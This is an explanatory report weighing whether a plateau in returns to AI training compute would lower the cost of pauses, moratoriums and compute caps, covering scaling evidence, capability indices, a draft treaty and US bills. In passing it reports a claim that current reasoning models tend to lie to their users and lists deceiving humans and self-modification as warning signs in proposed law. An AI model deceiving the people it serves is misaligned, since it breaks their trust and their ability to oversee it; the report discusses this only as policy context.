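# Whether a scaling plateau lowers the cost of AI pauses and binding compute limits

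## The argument and the terms it uses

A scaling plateau is a state of AI development in which much larger training runs bring little useful improvement. The AI industry grew under the opposite conditions. According to a history in TIME, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu showed in 2017 that adding data and computing power improved their systems by predictable amounts, and in 2020 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, named such patterns "scaling laws". Companies then invested hundreds of millions of dollars in larger clusters of chips. People who fear that very capable AI could cause a catastrophe have asked companies and governments to pause or cap the largest training runs. A common objection is that this would sacrifice too many of AI's potential benefits.

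A plateau seems to take the sting out of that reply. Suppose the next model would cost ten times as much to train as the last one and be hardly any better. A law against training it would then deprive the public of little, and the company that was going to pay for it might even be relieved. Spelled out, the argument makes four claims:

1. Larger training runs now yield little.
2. So a limit on them forgoes little.
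3. The limit still reduces risk.
4. Companies and governments therefore agree to it more easily.

Any one of these four claims can be false while the other three are true, even though the "so" and the "therefore" make each seem to follow from the one before. Explaining how requires some terms.

### Compute, training and inference

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal points. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this total a key determinant of what a large model can do, which is why lawmakers have used it to set thresholds. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the US executive order of October 2023 had one at 10²⁶, or a hundred trillion trillion operations. FLOP here count operations regardless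 of speed, so a slow cluster of chips can reach the same total as a fast one by running for longer.

Developers use training compute in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest, a model learns to predict a large body of data, most of it text. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which the developer gives the model tasks and rewards it for doing them well. Inference compute is the computing power used to run the finished model.

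Inference used to matter little to debates about limits, because running a model longer did not make it much cleverer. That changed in 2024 with o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's own charts showed its score on a hard mathematics test rising with the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and rising too with the compute spent on each question. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of spending, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

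effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute gains the equivalent of 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute, so it performs about as well as one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The rule is rough. Extra inference helps most where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and many of the techniques in use when the essay appeared stopped helping beyond some amount of inference.

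The remaining source of improvement is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Forethought estimates that the cost of training a model at the level of GPT-4 (OpenAI's best in 2023) falls by about a factor of four a year, from better algorithms and cheaper chips combined. The algorithmic part matters for any limit written in FLOP, because it means a fixed number of operations can train a stronger model each year.

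### Diminishing returns and a plateau

Returns to compute diminish when each further multiplication of it brings a smaller improvement than the one before. This is the normal condition of AI training and was so during the boom years. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from the compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that go into training it. In its simplest form it reads

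error = E + A / C^α

where C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Take α = 0.05, purely as an illustration. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes about 11% of the error above the floor. Starting from 100 units of such error, the first tenfold increase removes 11 units and the next removes a little under 10, at ten times the expense. The law is in perfect health throughout, and returns diminish from the first step.

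CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives figures for an earlier generation of code-writing models. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. A billion-dollar model would apparently reach 80%, and a trillion-dollar model 90%. Each additional percentage point therefore costs roughly $9 million in the first step, $180 million in the second and $100 billion in the last. But the record pass rates were already higher than all of these, because users had found cleverer ways to apply existing models.

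A plateau is a stronger condition than this, and calling something a plateau involves judging what counts as useful. The curve itself may flatten, for example because developers run short of good data, or the curve may hold while further scaling stops being worth the money. Forethought allows for the second possibility when it discusses reports, from unnamed employees of leading companies, that pretraining well beyond GPT-4's size had brought only modest gains. It says the scaling laws might still hold even if nobody could profitably exploit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that computation for a current frontier run costs about $500 million, projects $1–10 billion for the next generation, and warns that companies may cut back sharply if revenue does not follow. An economic plateau could end without any scientific discovery, as soon as chips got cheaper or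 demand grew.

AI can also keep improving when pretraining plateaus. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argued that reports of flat returns to pretraining did not show a hard ceiling on progress, because reasoning models had brought further gains.

### Three kinds of limit

A compute cap is a binding limit on either the compute used in a single training run or the hardware that one company or country may hold. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a cap on single runs. States would forbid training above a set number of FLOP, restrict research that would undermine that limit, and track new chips so that only monitored data centres received them. People could keep using existing models. A cap on hardware restricts more, because developers also use the same chips to run finished models and test new methods.

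A moratorium halts a whole class of activity, such as frontier training or the construction of data centres, for a fixed time or until some condition holds. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a long, worldwide moratorium that would end only when humanity had justified confidence that advanced AI development would not cause a catastrophe. Some work, such as narrow systems for biology and medicine, could continue in the meantime.

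A conditional halt is a commitment to stop only if a stated danger sign appears or a stated safeguard is missing. A company might promise to stop training a model if tests show that it can guide a novice through making a pathogen and the company cannot yet block such requests. The signatory gives up nothing until the stated condition is met.

A pause or a compute limit can apply to different stages of a model's life. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) separates the capacity to restrict training from the capacities to restrict post-training and inference. It points out that if a dangerous system already exists, rules about training are less relevant and governments would have to control the system's use.

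### How each claim can fail alone

Governments could agree to limit compute for reasons that don't depend on a plateau. Even if larger runs still brought large gains, a limit could sacrifice little if governments set it above anything companies plan to build soon, or lifted it after a few months so that the benefits were only delayed. It could still rule out the most dangerous runs. Governments could also sign an agreement out of fear. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this case for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. It argues that if a race endangers even the country that wins it, every leading country has a strong incentive to stay out.

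Even if scaling has plateaued, a limit may still have a high cost. Part of that cost is forgone value, the benefit lost because a limit prevented or delayed something. A small average gain can hide a large one, and CSET notes that relatively small improvements in performance may "unlock" valuable capabilities, or risky ones. The cost also depends on the type of limit. A ceiling on hardware would restrict inference and experiments as well as the giant training runs that had disappointed. The plateau may also end. Scott Singer, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told TIME that "you could hit a plateau and then hit extremely rapid gains", in which case a limit that had no cost when its parties signed it would later have a high one. They might still be right to sign it, but for reasons other than low cost.

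A limit can also require little sacrifice and have wide support, yet fail to reduce risk. If AI grows more dangerous through longer reasoning, a ceiling on training compute does not address that danger, and Forethought expects large-scale inference to threaten regulation based on training thresholds. A pause does not necessarily reduce risk either. In the model of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), if compute is not growing, a pause in which researchers learn nothing about safety only adds risk, because the world spends longer exposed to the hazard of the existing model. The result can reverse when compute keeps growing, because the laboratory then catches up after the pause and moves faster through the later stages, where it would otherwise have run further risks. In the paper's worked case, a pause that starts before month 12.8 lowers total risk and a later one raises it.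 But this reversal depends on extra compute speeding up development, which it presumably does less on a true plateau.

Formal work gives some support to the part of the argument about agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or pause together. It finds that a smaller advantage for the winner widens the range of conditions under which a mutual pause is stable, and that moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built widens it further. There is reason to think flat returns would shrink the winner's advantage. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that diminishing returns will bring models with small budgets close to the best ones, so that even a company able to scale exponentially faster than its rivals ends up with only a small lead.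 Their model assumes a fixed text-prediction task, and a lead in reinforcement learning might behave differently.

Yet firms may fail to agree on a pause even when they would give up little by pausing. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down, and at some levels of danger mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable outcomes. Greater hazard, faster progress on safety and more patience about the future move firms towards restraint. This is a problem for the plateau argument, because news that firms would lose little by pausing may also make the next model look harmless, which would reduce the fear that motivates them to negotiate. Governments also worry about whether they could respond in time to a rival's secret advance, and in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reciprocal restraint depends on whether they could.

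### Who has made the argument

The ideas of a pause and a plateau were both in public discussion by spring 2023. In March of that year an open letter asked for a six-month pause on training larger systems, and more than 30,000 people signed it, among them Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. TIME reported that the apparent speed of AI progress after GPT-4 prompted the letter, so its case for a pause did not rest on a plateau. A few weeks later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the era of giant models was ending and that developers would improve them in other ways. Fortune (2023) linked the remark to the expense of training, and The Decoder explained that he meant the number of parameters, which he said might keep growing anyway. At the same event, Fox News reported, he answered the letter by saying that OpenAI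 was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. Someone who missed the point about parameters could have combined the two remarks and asked what he would lose by pausing.

The subject returned in November 2024, when several news organisations reported that the newest large models had disappointed the companies training them. In *CONFIRMED*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had predicted diminishing returns for years, took this as proof of them and complained that US policy on AI had assumed the reverse. Parmy Olson, in a column that ran in the Taipei Times, thought a slowdown would give regulators time to design better guardrails and might turn developers' attention from capability to safety. She did not ask for a cap. She described the slowdown as happening by itself, which can just as easily become a reason to leave the law unchanged. Tan, commenting on the Effective Altruism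 Forum, likewise wrote that development through bigger training runs had "already naturally 'paused'", and concluded that governance now had to cover inference. The Centre for Future Generations wanted policymakers to use the slowdown to fund research into making AI trustworthy.

Singer came closest to making the claim about agreement. He told TIME that the US could become more willing to negotiate with China on safety if its perceived lead shrank. He also said that a stall at the frontier could set off a national push for breakthroughs, which counts against the claim. TIME raised the possibility that safety would drop off the political agenda if people perceived a slowdown.

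None of these writers combines all four claims into one case for limits. This report reconstructs that argument from remarks like theirs and from the game-theoretic papers of 2026, and nobody quoted here has set out to defend all of it. Even its starting claim, that scaling has plateaued, is disputed. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's research chief, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that pretraining "isn't dead". Much of what follows is therefore about what a plateau would imply if there were one.

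## Whether returns to larger training runs have flattened

People who say that scaling has plateaued may mean that extra pretraining compute hardly improves a model any more if the developer's methods stay the same, that the largest training runs have stopped growing, that post-training and longer reasoning have stopped producing gains, or that the best AI systems are no longer getting much better. These distinctions mattered little for years, because runs kept growing and bigger runs gave better models, but the trends diverged in 2024 and 2025.

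### Why the largest runs stopped growing

The reports of November 2024 concerned pretraining, and the next big model seemed to confirm them. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 after pretraining it with about ten times the compute of GPT-4. According to *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, an essay on the model's reception, GPT-4.5 did worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model 50 times cheaper, and within a month and a half OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, which collects data on AI trends, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found the model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic.

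GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before, but Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 had probably used less than GPT-4.5, though the exact numbers are uncertain (*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, 2025).

Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI had found a better use for its compute. Until around September 2024, most developers had spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. They then found ways to scale post-training, and for a while tripling post-training compute improved models at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could now reach the same level with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. Epoch calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate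 from limited data. Scaling post-training on a model of GPT-4.5's size would have taken more experiments and more post-training data than OpenAI had time for while it was behind Anthropic in coding.

Chips were also scarce. By Josh You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 of them at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size GPT-5 would have been on the old trend, would have used about half of them for three months. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, on having to spread its training over several clusters because no single one was large enough.

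OpenAI's final training run shrank while its overall use of compute grew. Epoch AI's comparison leaves out experiments, which took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch expected the dip to be temporary. Developers were increasing post-training compute so fast, by one estimate tenfold every four months, that Epoch expected it to match pretraining compute soon. The gains available from small amounts of compute would then run out. Epoch thought GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credited the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". This fits Epoch's forecast but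 doesn't establish how much compute OpenAI used.

### What extra pretraining still buys

Measuring the return to pretraining requires models that differ in pretraining compute and little else. Meta's Llama 3 family comes close, with eight text-only versions released within eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The essay on GPT-4.5 fits a trend to these models, extends it to GPT-4.5's estimated compute, and finds that GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as the trend predicted. On this account, GPT-4.5 disappointed people because they compared it with the many improved models OpenAI had released since GPT-4, not because the extra compute had failed to improve performance.

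The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a rough check. It combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), nearly 40 of them when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* appeared, into one number per model. For a sense of the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of June 2024, has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. These pairs come from Epoch AI's table of August 2026:

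| What changed | Models | Index | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, from 8 to 70 billion parameters | Llama 3.1 | 115.4 to 125.5 | 10.1 |
| Size, from 70 to 405 billion parameters | Llama 3.1 | 125.5 to 129.0 | 3.5 |
| Methods and data, with size fixed | Llama 3 70B to Llama 3.3 70B | 122.6 to 127.4 | 4.9 |
| Reasoning training on the same pretrained model | DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | 133.1 to 139.7 | 6.6 |
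| Ten times the pretraining compute, and two years of better methods | GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 126.2 to 137.6 | 11.4 |

Meta trained the three Llama 3.1 models on about the same amount of text, so compute rose roughly in line with model size. The gain per tenfold increase in compute was about 11 points from the smallest model to the middle one, and between 4 and 5 points from the middle one to the largest. On these estimates, returns diminish steeply but don't vanish. The estimates are uncertain, however, because Epoch's error ranges for the two larger models overlap.

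The table shows that Meta's 70-billion-parameter model gained 4.9 points between April and December without getting larger, which undercuts the essay's assumption that Meta's methods hardly improved over those eight months. The Llama trend therefore partly reflects better methods as well as larger models, and the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 mixes the two even more.

Kimi K2 and a revised DeepSeek-R1, both from Chinese developers, score higher than GPT-4.5 on Epoch's index, and Kimi K2 does so without being a reasoning model. A comment under *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that both were pretrained with 100 to 200 times less compute than GPT-4.5. This doesn't show that GPT-4.5's extra compute was worthless, because the two models also used newer methods. Their scores are good evidence of how fast methods improved, but they reveal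 very little about what the new methods would do with 100 times the compute.

Public evidence on pretraining alone mostly stops at GPT-4.5. Epoch's staff say compute data for closed models, especially recent ones, is much more limited. If returns flattened around 10²⁷ FLOP, outsiders might not know.

### Post-training and longer reasoning

DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest case of improvement without a larger pretraining run. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to teach a model it had already pretrained to reason, and gained 6.6 points on Epoch's capability index in under a month. Epoch finds that the frontier of its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

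How far this can go is less clear. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay from spring 2025, suggests that reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities that a model already acquired in pretraining. It cites a Tsinghua University experiment that gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models did better after reinforcement learning when given few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. If that result held generally, post-training could bring a model closer to the limit set by pretraining but could not raise that limit.

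The essay said only time would tell, and later results are now available. The highest score on Epoch's index rose from 147 in April 2025, with OpenAI's o3, to 162 in June 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If reinforcement learning had little more to contribute after o3, then those 15 points must have come from better pretraining, better algorithms or longer inference, but we can't determine which from the index.

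Longer inference certainly supplied some of the most recent gains. Anthropic (2026) announced its newest models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 then took first place on the Intelligence Index, a composite test run by Artificial Analysis, with a score of 65. But record scores alone don't show the increase in cost. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, points out that the model needed an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and produced almost four times as much text as the median competitor.

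They would also miss how quickly the cost of a given score falls. Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Sol matched GPT-6 Astra, which was then less than three months old, at about 15% of the cost per task.

### Capability at the frontier in 2026

Epoch's index showed no plateau in the year after GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra's score as 166 in September 2026. Another edition of the index gives 167, because Epoch re-estimates the values as results come in. Both scores imply a gain of about 15 points a year, much the same pace as before.

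The autumn updates also show scores rising. A chart by the visualisation group Globaia, which uses Epoch's data, puts the frontier at 174. It puts GPT-4 at 122, while Epoch's August table has 126, so the two editions aren't exactly comparable and the eight-point rise is approximate. On the Artificial Analysis index, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and came second to Fable 5.2.

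Composite scores can understate or overstate the gains from one model to the next. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reported that it performed about as well on the Artificial Analysis index as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A week later, after two revisions to the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the same two models at 53 for Astra and 47 for Sol. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report on the revisions, explains that the company had removed GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the best models had no room left to improve. An observer using the old version could therefore have mistaken the limits of a test for a plateau in the models. But the company had also added tests of command-line work and office automation, which are Astra's strengths, so the new gap may overstate its lead.

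A higher index score doesn't necessarily mean a more useful model. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, on tasks from Epoch's own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This is a reason to doubt that 24 index points equal any particular amount of economic value. It doesn't show that the models have stopped improving, because that would require giving the same test to successive generations.

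### The case for a slowdown still to come

In several forecasts, compute soon grows more slowly, mostly because of money and construction. Epoch AI separately analysed lead times, the wait between planning a project and using the result. Renting chips takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and building a new data centre takes one or two years. At around $300 billion of investment, an AI company would need new chip factories, which take four or five years. Each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time, and investors will want to see what one step earned before they pay for the next. When Epoch wrote, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute and was expanding it 2.2-fold each year. Extrapolating that growth gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

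Epoch applies this to a company's whole stock of compute, so training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave them a larger share of it. Companies can also build data centres faster than usual, as Elon Musk's xAI did when it built Colossus in 122 days.

*Slowdown After 2028* estimates that between GPT-4's cluster in 2022 and the one planned for Abilene, Texas, in 2026, training systems grew about 3.55-fold a year, while their cost rose 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, the 2028 system would cost $140 billion, which the essay describes as just about plausible. The 2030 system would cost $770 billion, which it describes as implausible unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once budgets stop rising, growth would come only from cheaper chips, at about 1.4-fold a year. The essay projects a 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028, with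 the next 2,000-fold increase taking until about 2050. A commenter thought 1.56-fold a year more likely for the later period, which is still less than half the current pace.

The essay's point about data is more relevant to returns. Modern "sparse" models, which use only part of the network for each word, need more text to make good use of their compute. A 2026-scale run might ideally use 400 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a 2028-scale run 1,400 trillion. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, holds perhaps 240 trillion before any filtering. Developers can repeat text about five times with little loss and up to fifteen times with some benefit, but after that extra compute improves the model less. Synthetic data and video may or may not fill the gap. As long as new text lasts, progress continues at exponential expense "rather than genuinely plateauing", according to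 one reply in the discussion.

Forecasts like these have a mixed record. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that land, energy and building times would slow the growth of training runs, and that most gains would then come from better software. Growth slowed sooner, with GPT-5 itself, largely because post-training gave more improvement for the money. The prediction about software looks right in hindsight. But it would have been wrong to infer from the forecast that capability would stall, at least by Epoch's index.

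### One or two points for ten times the compute

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) claims that each tenfold increase in training compute now adds only one or two percentage points to a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

Shukla plotted models' scores against their estimated compute and drew an S-shaped curve anchored to Llama 3 70B at about 10²⁴ FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 10²⁵. Shukla took the rate at which error falls from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues. The curve reaches 90% near 10²⁵ FLOP and levels off near 95%. Its slope is about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 at 10²⁶ and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷, so "one or two points" summarizes only the far end of the curve.

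Shukla's inputs are unreliable. Anthropic has not published the training compute of Claude 4.1. For Llama 3 70B, the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, over about 15 trillion tokens, gives roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is six times Shukla's figure, a serious error when the two points that fix the curve are only a factor of ten apart. Shukla also borrows an exponent of 0.34 from Hoffmann's formula, where it describes how error falls as the number of parameters grows. The same formula implies an exponent of about 0.15 for compute, so error would approach its floor much more slowly.

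The inputs worry me more because the conclusion follows from the choice of curve, since an S-curve always flattens. Shukla tried other families of curve and found that they agreed at high compute, but the ones named also level off, so their agreement doesn't test whether there is a ceiling. MMLU-Pro would impose a ceiling anyway, because scores can't exceed 100%. If scores top out at 95%, a model at 90% can gain only five more points, however much more capable it becomes. Gaining two of them would eliminate 40% of its correctable mistakes, which might be a big improvement or a trivial one.

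Epoch AI designed its index to avoid this problem. It fits a separate S-curve to each benchmark, so that harder tests can still distinguish models when easier ones no longer do. Near-maximum scores on one test can't establish that returns to compute have flattened in general. Shukla still expects gains from post-training, better architectures and longer inference.

### Which plateau the argument needs

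The argument that compute limits would sacrifice little starts from the claim that larger training runs yield little. A company's decision to do a smaller run is weak evidence for that claim. OpenAI's choice of a smaller run in 2025 suggests that pretraining offered a lower return than post-training at the time, but more pretraining could still have been worthwhile. The chip shortage is, if anything, evidence against the claim, since companies wouldn't ration chips they had no use for.

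Slower growth after 2028 wouldn't show that returns had fallen either. Growth could slow because nobody can finance a $770 billion cluster, even if that cluster would train a far better model than any other.

The plateau argument requires that returns to training compute have flattened for the best current methods, across pretraining and post-training combined. A cap on a run's total FLOP counts both, so a plateau in pretraining alone is not enough if reinforcement learning can still turn extra compute into better models. Rising overall capability doesn't by itself refute such a plateau, because better algorithms and longer inference could have produced the rise even if returns to training compute had flattened. But nobody has shown that this happened, and the best public comparisons, which reach about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, show diminishing but still positive returns.

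## The limits that have been proposed and which of them get cheaper

Suppose, contrary to the public evidence, that increasing training compute beyond some size, say 10²⁶ FLOP, brought no further gains. A law against runs above 10²⁶ would then sacrifice almost nothing, but a law against runs above 10²⁴ would still give up the gains from the two tenfold increases in between. So a cap would sacrifice little only if lawmakers set it at or above the point where the gains stop. The main proposals set their caps well below that point or restrict something other than training.

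### A cap on single training runs

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers human extinction the likely result of building superintelligence, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, members of a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could go ahead only under supervision. The developer would have to disclose its code and data beforehand, use only permitted methods, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

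Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so their treaty limits the number of operations used to train them. They set the limit at 10²⁴ operations because they expected models trained with that much compute to be safe with the algorithms of 2025, and because it left some room for the algorithms to improve.

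The cap was already low when Scher and colleagues proposed it. They counted between 50 and 100 existing models above it, and DeepSeek-V3 had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. GPT-4.5, at an estimated 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was about 250 times over the cap. GPT-6 is even further over if Epoch AI's forecast for it was right.

Meta's Llama 3.1 models give an idea of how steep the curve is around the cap. By the usual estimate, training took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for the 8-billion-parameter model, which is below the cap, and about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter model, which is above it. The larger model scores 10 points higher on Epoch's index. Going from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters added only 3.5 points.

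People could still use every existing model under the treaty, so it would not push the world back to the level of the smallest Llama. But methods do improve, so a company that had lost interest in larger runs would still want to repeat a run of the same size with better algorithms and fresher data, and the cap forbids that too. If the plateau extended to methods as well, existing models would be nearly as good as AI was going to get, and the world would lose little under the treaty.

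The draft contains an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After about five years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match what a run of 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP achieves at the start. The treaty's restrictions on research are meant to slow that decline, so the wait would probably be longer.

The limit on post-training may hold back more progress than the limit on pretraining. Under the treaty, any further training of a model that predates it counts as post-training. At the old ratio of 1% post-training to pretraining, a model pretrained with 10²⁵ FLOP would just reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP. Reasoning models go far beyond that ratio. The draft puts DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its base model, DeepSeek-V3, at 3 × 10²⁴. Both figures are rounded, but the difference roughly suggests that the reasoning training behind R1's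 6.6-point gain was several times over the limit. If pretraining has plateaued and post-training hasn't, a government that signed the treaty because of the pretraining plateau would mostly be giving up gains from post-training.

Some of the treaty's burdens don't depend on how good the next model would be. To prevent secret training, the treaty would require every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, to be housed at a declared site open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, which explains why the treaty exempts smaller clusters. But three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would be subject to inspection, even if their owner had never trained a large model. Scher and colleagues concede that inspections could leak sensitive information and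 that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They would also allow supervised training runs above the cap for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, which would preserve some of the forgone value whether or not returns had flattened.

The treaty lets its technical body change the thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests lowering the cap whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. This would keep the permitted level of capability roughly constant. A fixed cap allows more capable models as algorithms improve, so complying with it becomes less of a sacrifice over time.

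### A halt to building data centres

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, and it has no threshold in FLOP. A site counts as an AI data centre if anybody uses it for the "development or operation" of AI models at scale. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that take at least 20 kilowatts each. This second test applies whether or not the site runs AI, so a large liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting would presumably meet it.

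Existing data centres could keep running, but it is less clear whether their owners could replace old chips with new ones. The bill doesn't define "upgrading", though its definition of a data centre includes equipment such as server racks. If new chips count as an upgrade, the moratorium would cost more each year as the installed hardware fell further behind.

The moratorium would last until Congress had passed laws on a long list of subjects, including federal approval of AI products before release, protection against job losses, household electricity bills, the climate, and a right for local communities to refuse a data centre. One of these laws would have to explicitly end the moratorium. Nothing on the list depends on what larger training runs can achieve. The Senate bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or deploying AI at scale, to countries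 without comparable laws.

Flat returns to training help this proposal much less than they help a cap on training runs, because most of the hardware is used for other work. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) assumes that companies use 40% of their AI compute in 2025 and 2026 to train the models they release, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models and to research experiments. If that is about right, 60 to 70% of the demand for chips would remain even if training became worthless.

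A plateau might even raise the cost of a moratorium. A company that can't improve its model with more training can let it reason for longer, as Anthropic seems to have done with Fable 5.2, which takes 45 minutes per task. Longer reasoning requires more hardware for each customer. But customers may lose interest if new models stop improving. Companies would then cancel data centres themselves, and a moratorium would cost little. The low cost would be due to weak demand for AI services, which flat returns to training wouldn't necessarily cause.

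### A ban defined by capability and a pause defined by compute

In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause, and the two depend on different measurements.

The permanent ban depends on what a system can do. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied it to AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The wording was narrower by the time they unveiled the bill on 23 September. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) quotes a definition that requires a system to exceed humans "across most domains". Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity. The change could be worth a great deal of money to AI companies,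 because the first definition would have outlawed roughly what they hope to sell, a system that matches people at most office work.

A ban on superintelligence requires no sacrifice if training returns are flat and nothing else makes AI more capable, because then nobody can build one. If AI keeps improving through better methods and longer reasoning, the ban will eventually forbid as much as it would have without the plateau.

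The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. How much this ban would cost depends on how strictly regulators interpret it. Scher and colleagues write that current models, especially reasoning models, already tend to lie to their users. A strict interpretation could therefore ban products people use every day, whose value doesn't depend on the next training run. Casar evidently has a looser interpretation in mind, since he told reporters that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

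The temporary pause does rely on compute. It applies to "advanced AI", which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Work on these systems would stop immediately and could resume once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell the systems. Roll Call also reports that companies would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before release.

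A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is ten times MIRI's but a twenty-fifth of GPT-4.5's estimated compute. In the Llama 3.1 family, it falls between the 70-billion and 405-billion models, which score 3.5 points apart. Based on that family's figures, the pause gives up less per year than the treaty. It also ends sooner if the department hires quickly, whereas MIRI's researchers think a halt might have to last for decades.

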